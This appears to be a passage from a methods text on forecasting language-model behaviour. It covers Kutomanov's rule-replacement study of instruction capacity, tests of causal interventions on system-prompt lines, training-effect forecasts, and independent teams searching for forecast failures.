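In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) varied the number of factors in an unusually controlled task. He gave GPT-4o mini texts of random words and lists of rules, such as replacing every "lake" with "stone", and had a program check each replacement. The texts contained 20 to 10,240 words, and the lists 1 to 256 rules. He collected 642,430 replacements from 2,958 requests. Because each rule affects only its own word, adding rules gives the model more to do without making any single rule harder to follow.

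He modelled the log-odds of a correct replacement as a sum of effects, much like the user and setting effects above. With the other loads as low as possible, the model could follow about 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of replacements right. When every word in the text had a rule, that number fell to 18 or 19.

Some interactions depended on which measures Kutomanov used to describe the task. With eight rules, GPT-4o mini made about half of the replacements correctly in a text with eight distinct words, but nearly all of them in a longer text with 64. The number of rules therefore seemed to have a different effect in each text. Kutomanov accounted for this by adding a measure of the share of distinct words that had a rule, which was 100% in the shorter text and 12.5% in the longer one. A developer can calculate that share before running the model.

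The effects of text length and word position did not add up in this way. Doubling the length lowered the log-odds by 1.4 to 1.8 near the start of the answer, but by almost nothing far into it. Kutomanov therefore estimated a separate number for each combination of length and position. The resulting curves all stayed level at first, then fell by about 2.67 for every doubling of the position. Only their starting level differed with length.

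Adding more interaction terms improved the fit to the data but didn't improve forecasts for new combinations of length, rules and repetitions as much. This is what we would expect if the few-mechanism view were right. However, Kutomanov repeatedly used such forecasts to decide which measures to keep, so the new combinations influenced the model they were used to test. A stronger test would keep the final model unchanged and try it on combinations that weren't used to choose the measures.

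The task is also far simpler than a real conversation, and the test covers one small model from 2024. Ordinary instructions are often harder to separate, because a length limit can conflict with a request for detail. Even so, Kutomanov cites work by Harada and colleagues in which the number of instructions alone predicted how often a model followed all of them, with an error of about 10%. This held for combinations the researchers had not used to fit the forecast. Anyone who proposes a more elaborate account of instruction-following should show that it beats this baseline.

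### Changing the supposed mechanism

A forecast based on the general alignment factor might succeed without identifying a cause. To test whether something is a cause, researchers have to change it and predict the effect in every cell, including the cells where they expect no effect.

Suppose the researchers in the earlier example think that a one-line warning about medical advice in the system's instructions raises the refusal rate by 10 points in 60 of the 300 cells. They predict that deleting the line will lower the rate by 10 points in those cells and leave the other 240 unchanged. On the few-mechanism view, both predictions should hold. On the case-by-case view, the effect should vary widely among the 60 cells, in ways that no known feature predicts, and should also appear in some of the 240.

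With 200 conversations before the deletion and 200 after, the difference between a cell's two rates typically varies by 2.1 × √2 = 3.0 points by chance. About 12 of the 240 cells will therefore seem to move by 6 points or more even if the deletion has no effect.

The average change across the 240 cells can't distinguish the two views either. If 40 cells rise by 9 points, 40 fall by 9 and the rest stay the same, the average change is zero. But the changes will have a typical size of 6 points instead of 3, so the researchers should compare the spread of the changes with the spread expected from chance.

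Some studies in earlier sections ran parts of this test. Gringras restored the missing answer options in one scaffold and found that most models recovered, but Llama 4 did not. Because harm after narrow training falls with distance from the training examples, researchers could run another version by choosing new training data, forecasting where harm should appear, and checking that distant prompts stay safe.

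*From Data to Behavior* (2026) forecast the effects of training before it took place. In a test called Panda, its method predicted that an unintended behaviour would appear in 23.2% of answers from Qwen2.5 32B after training. The actual rate was 63.4%. The forecast got the direction right but was too low by a factor of 2.7, while two simpler methods, based on keywords and meanings in the training data, predicted 0%. For a smaller model, the forecast took about 7 minutes of computing time, compared with 42 minutes for the training itself.

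Interventions can give misleading results when they change more than researchers intend. Deleting the line about medical advice also shortens the instructions, so the researchers should compare the effect with that of replacing the line with a harmless one of the same length. Very strong steering can damage a model so that it does everything less often, which could look like a successful intervention on any behaviour. Cells where the behaviour is rare make poor controls. If the system refuses once in 1,000 conversations, a sample of 200 will usually contain no refusals either before or after the change.

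### Letting someone else look for exceptions

People who build a forecast tend to test it on the cases they had in mind when they built it, but an independent team can look elsewhere. The forecasters first publish a prediction for every cell, with a margin of error. The team then studies the predictions and the system, and names the cells where it expects the forecast to fail. Finally, someone runs new conversations in those cells and compares the results with the predictions.

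If the few-mechanism view is right, the team should find few failures outside the stated margin, and measurable features should explain them. If the case-by-case view is right, such failures should be common and have different causes, so that explaining one doesn't help predict the next.

The team needs new conversations because the largest error among 200 cells already measured would be about 6 points by chance alone, even if every forecast were perfect. Running 2,000 new conversations in the chosen cell would reduce the typical chance error to about 0.7 points.

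The team should also test some cells chosen at random. Suppose forecasts fail in 12 of the 30 cells that the team picked and in 2 of 30 random ones. Then the forecasts work in most cells, and the team knows something about where they don't. If the team can state what it knows as a rule, such as "forecasts fail when the user pastes in a long document", the forecasters can add it to their model. If forecasts instead fail in 12 of the 30 cells in each group, failures are common and the team can't tell where they will occur, which is much stronger evidence for the case-by-case view.

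A team that finds no failures may not have looked hard enough. Even if all forecasts succeed in 50 randomly chosen cells, up to about 6% of cells (roughly 18 of the 300) could still contain failures. A team can also find failures too easily by inventing situations that no user would encounter. Both sides should therefore agree beforehand which cells count, though a very harmful failure may matter even if it affects few people.

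Zhou and colleagues, Smolin and Wilder, and Kutomanov all chose the tests for their own forecasts. Letting critics choose them would be most informative over several rounds, with the forecasters revising their model after each round and the critics then choosing new cells. If failures per 30 cells fall from 12 to 4 and then to 1, the forecasters are learning rules that carry over to new cells. If failures stay near 12 however many rules the forecasters add, each rule explains only the failures that prompted it.
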